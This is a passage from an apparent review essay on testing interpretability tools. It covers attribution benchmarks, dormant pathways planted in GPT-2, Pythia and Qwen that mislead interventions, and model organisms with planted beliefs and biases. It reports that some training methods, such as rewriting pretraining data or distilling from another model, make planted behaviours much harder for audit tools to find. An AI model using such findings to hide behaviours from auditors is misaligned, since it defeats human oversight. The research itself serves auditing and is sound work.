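Their advantage in accuracy is small. A simple program that generated 200,000 random decision trees and took a vote among those consistent with the ten cases reached 77.1% without using the model's internals, nearly as high as the gradient, although it was designed with the information that the rule was a tree. The F1 scores are better evidence for attribution, because the program's F1 score was only 68.0%. A correct attribution identifies the relevant fields but not the thresholds, so GPT-5.1 still had to infer the thresholds from ten cases. With four-field rules, accuracy was between 57% and 61% for every tool.

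In the car scenario, both gradient methods gave each field a clearly higher attribution score in models that used it than in models that didn't. But a user normally has one model and has to compare different fields within it. The average gradient score for price was 45.6 in models that ignored the price, while the average for colour was 25.8 in models that used the colour. One likely reason is that a field's score is a sum over its tokens, so fields with longer values tend to score higher. RelP largely avoided this problem, with its lowest average for a relevant field (7.7) just above its highest for an irrelevant one (7.3).

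The sparse autoencoder's failure is harder to interpret. Zhong and colleagues scored a field by the active features whose automatically written descriptions mentioned it. For the version in the table, the descriptions hardly ever mentioned the car fields, so the low score may reflect the descriptions as much as the features. The autoencoders also came from the original Gemma 2, so they may have no feature for a rule that the model learned later.

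Pando establishes which fields change the answer but not how the model combines them, and Zhong and colleagues don't claim that the network contains an explicit decision tree. The trained matrices change only the attention heads, so the model probably uses its existing MLPs for some steps, such as comparing numbers. Pando can therefore test input attribution but has no correct answer for component attribution, and a circuit tracer could describe the computation correctly without helping GPT-5.1 state the rule.

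### Pathways written into the network

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added known components to pretrained language models to test interventions, which most component attribution depends on. An intervention can push activations into a state that never occurs on real inputs, and this may activate parts of the network that normally do nothing. The model may then give the expected answer through a mechanism it doesn't ordinarily use, and a researcher who sees only the answer will draw the wrong conclusion about how the model works.

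Liu and Chen built such dormant routes on purpose. Each planted unit computes

a = ReLU(u · x − b)

where x is the normalised input to one MLP layer at the last token, u is a fixed direction, and b is slightly more than the largest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt. If the largest value is 5 and b is 5.3, the unit returns 0 on every prompt. If an intervention raises u · x to 6.3, the unit returns 1 and changes the scores of the possible answers.

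Units were planted 24 at a time in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks were to choose between "is" and "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet", and between "he" and "she" after one such as "The king from Paris said that".

The planted units affect the output in one of four ways. They can write to it directly, drive existing neurons one at a time, or spread their signal over 64 neurons. In these three designs, individual neurons behave abnormally when the pathway is active. The fourth design spreads the signal over 128 neurons and keeps each within its normal range, so only their combination is unusual.

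Switching off the planted pathways gives an exact test of whether each intervention's success depended on them. Suppose an intervention gives the expected answer a lead of 4. If the lead falls to 1 with the pathways off, they supplied most of it, but the intervention would have succeeded without them. If the lead falls to −1, the intervention needed the pathways to succeed.

### How often interventions were misled

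The most revealing results concern distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction in activation space such that swapping only the component along it between two prompts changes the answer as expected. For DAS trained with the pathways present, the table shows the percentage of successful swaps in which the pathways supplied more than half of the answer's lead. The ranges cover the three designs that make individual neurons behave abnormally.

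| Model | Pronouns, abnormal neurons | Pronouns, normal ranges | Verbs, abnormal neurons | Verbs, normal ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95 | 17 | 0–7 | 7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91 | 16 | 17–26 | 18 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97 | 6 | 46–47 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100 | 25 | 47–76 | 38 |

DAS could also give misleading results when trained on the unmodified models. When Liu and Chen applied the directions it learned with swaps of up to four times the normal size, the pathways with abnormal neurons dominated 31–77% of the successes on the pronoun task.

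They also barred DAS from the direction it had found in the unmodified model and from the 32 main components of the activations. This should have left little of the model's usual signal for the pronoun, but DAS still changed the answer in 8–26% of cases with the same three designs. The planted pathways dominated in 76–100% of those successes. A researcher relying on the success rate would have located the pronoun's gender in a part of the activations that the model hardly uses for it.

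These percentages depend on how strong Liu and Chen made the pathways. The percentages show that DAS will use an easy shortcut if there is one, but they don't measure how often trained models contain such shortcuts.

To look for natural cases, Liu and Chen developed a test that needs no planted pathway. It restricts every later MLP neuron to its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the answer's lead disappears. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions lost more than a typical lead. But the test detected at most 2.6% of the successes that depended on planted pathways with neurons in their normal ranges, so it can't rule out that trained models contain such pathways.

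The restricted version of DAS produced suspicious successes in the unmodified Qwen model. On the verb task, 49 of 154 exceeded the threshold when Liu and Chen excluded only one main component. They couldn't confirm that these successes used the wrong mechanism because the model had no planted answer.

When a swap still works with the planted pathways switched off, Liu and Chen know that it didn't need them, but it may depend on another dormant route that training happened to produce. Their test would penalize a detector for correctly flagging such a route. The models behave as before on the benchmark prompts, but other text could push u · x above b and activate the units.

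### Ruling out a second route

Suppose a planted unit adds 3 to a score whenever a marker is present, and an existing attention head does the same. The model answers yes if the total exceeds 2. Both parts contribute, but the benchmark's known answer includes only the planted unit.

Switching off the planted unit exposes the problem, because the answer stays yes. If the answer had changed, that would show the unit was necessary, but not that it produced the answer on its own. In Pando, for instance, removing the LoRA matrices would restore the original model, which never learned the rule. This would show that the matrices are needed, but not that the attention heads they modify compute the rule on their own. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reaches a related conclusion, that a successful edit alone can't show where a behaviour is located. In its main example, the evidence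 for a location looked strong at first but disappeared when the researchers used the best possible edits.

A stronger check would swap the planted mechanism's output between two prompts that differ only in the cue, as InterpBench's training swaps activations between inputs. The cue's effect on the answer should disappear from the prompt that contains the cue and appear in the other. In the example above, the effect appears in the prompt without the cue but also remains in the one with it, because the head still supplies 3.

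Even this check has limits. Liu and Chen point out that an intervention can itself trigger backup behaviour, so an answer that survives it may come from a part that is inactive in normal use. The check also covers only the prompts tested. InterpBench's strictness loss can discourage bypasses during training, but someone who adds a mechanism to a pretrained language model has to look for bypasses afterwards.

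### Whether planted mechanisms are easier to find

Most of the evidence comes from model organisms, models that researchers train to show a particular unwanted or unusual behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 of them, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The difference between each model's activations and those of its original revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even on seemingly unrelated text. The paper concludes that these traces are artificially strong compared with those of realistic training, and recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the fine-tuning data.

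Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the effect of training more directly. They trained 61 models of about 1 billion parameters to treat false claims about baking cakes as true, to favour Italian food, or to mention submarines in military contexts. For each behaviour they used up to seven training methods, tuned so that the resulting models showed the behaviour about equally often. The methods still produced large differences in how easily interpretability tools could identify the behaviour.

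In the most realistic method, researchers rewrote or added to part of a model's original training data and repeated that stage of its training. This often made the planted behaviour harder to find than fine-tuning a finished model did. Training a different model on text generated by a model with the planted behaviour generally made the behaviour even harder to find, by a large margin. So at least some planted behaviours are easy to find because of how researchers planted them.

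These studies tested whether a tool can reveal that a behaviour exists, not whether it attributes a given output correctly. The closest evidence on attribution comes from Pando, where Zhong and colleagues mixed general text into the training data at a ratio of one to four. On rules with up to three fields, RelP beat having no tool by 7.3 percentage points without mixing, 3.3 with instruction data and 8.6 with web text. Mixing had no consistent effect, but each figure comes from only 60 models, and the rules were still added by fine-tuning a finished model.

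Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool that fails in their simplified setting is unlikely to succeed at auditing real models. This assumes that planted rules are easier for every kind of tool. A planted rule may be harder for a sparse autoencoder trained before the rule was added. If so, the autoencoder's failure on Pando is weak evidence about how it would perform on behaviours the model already had when the autoencoder was trained.

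Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, propose checking that a model with a planted behaviour shows that behaviour, keeps its general abilities, and still has natural-looking activations and written reasoning. When they planted demographic biases in clinical reasoning, training on preferences between pairs of answers kept the model closer to the original than ordinary fine-tuning did. These checks can identify models that the planting has visibly distorted, but they can't show that a planted bias works like one learned in ordinary training. That would require finding a natural example of the same bias and comparing the two.
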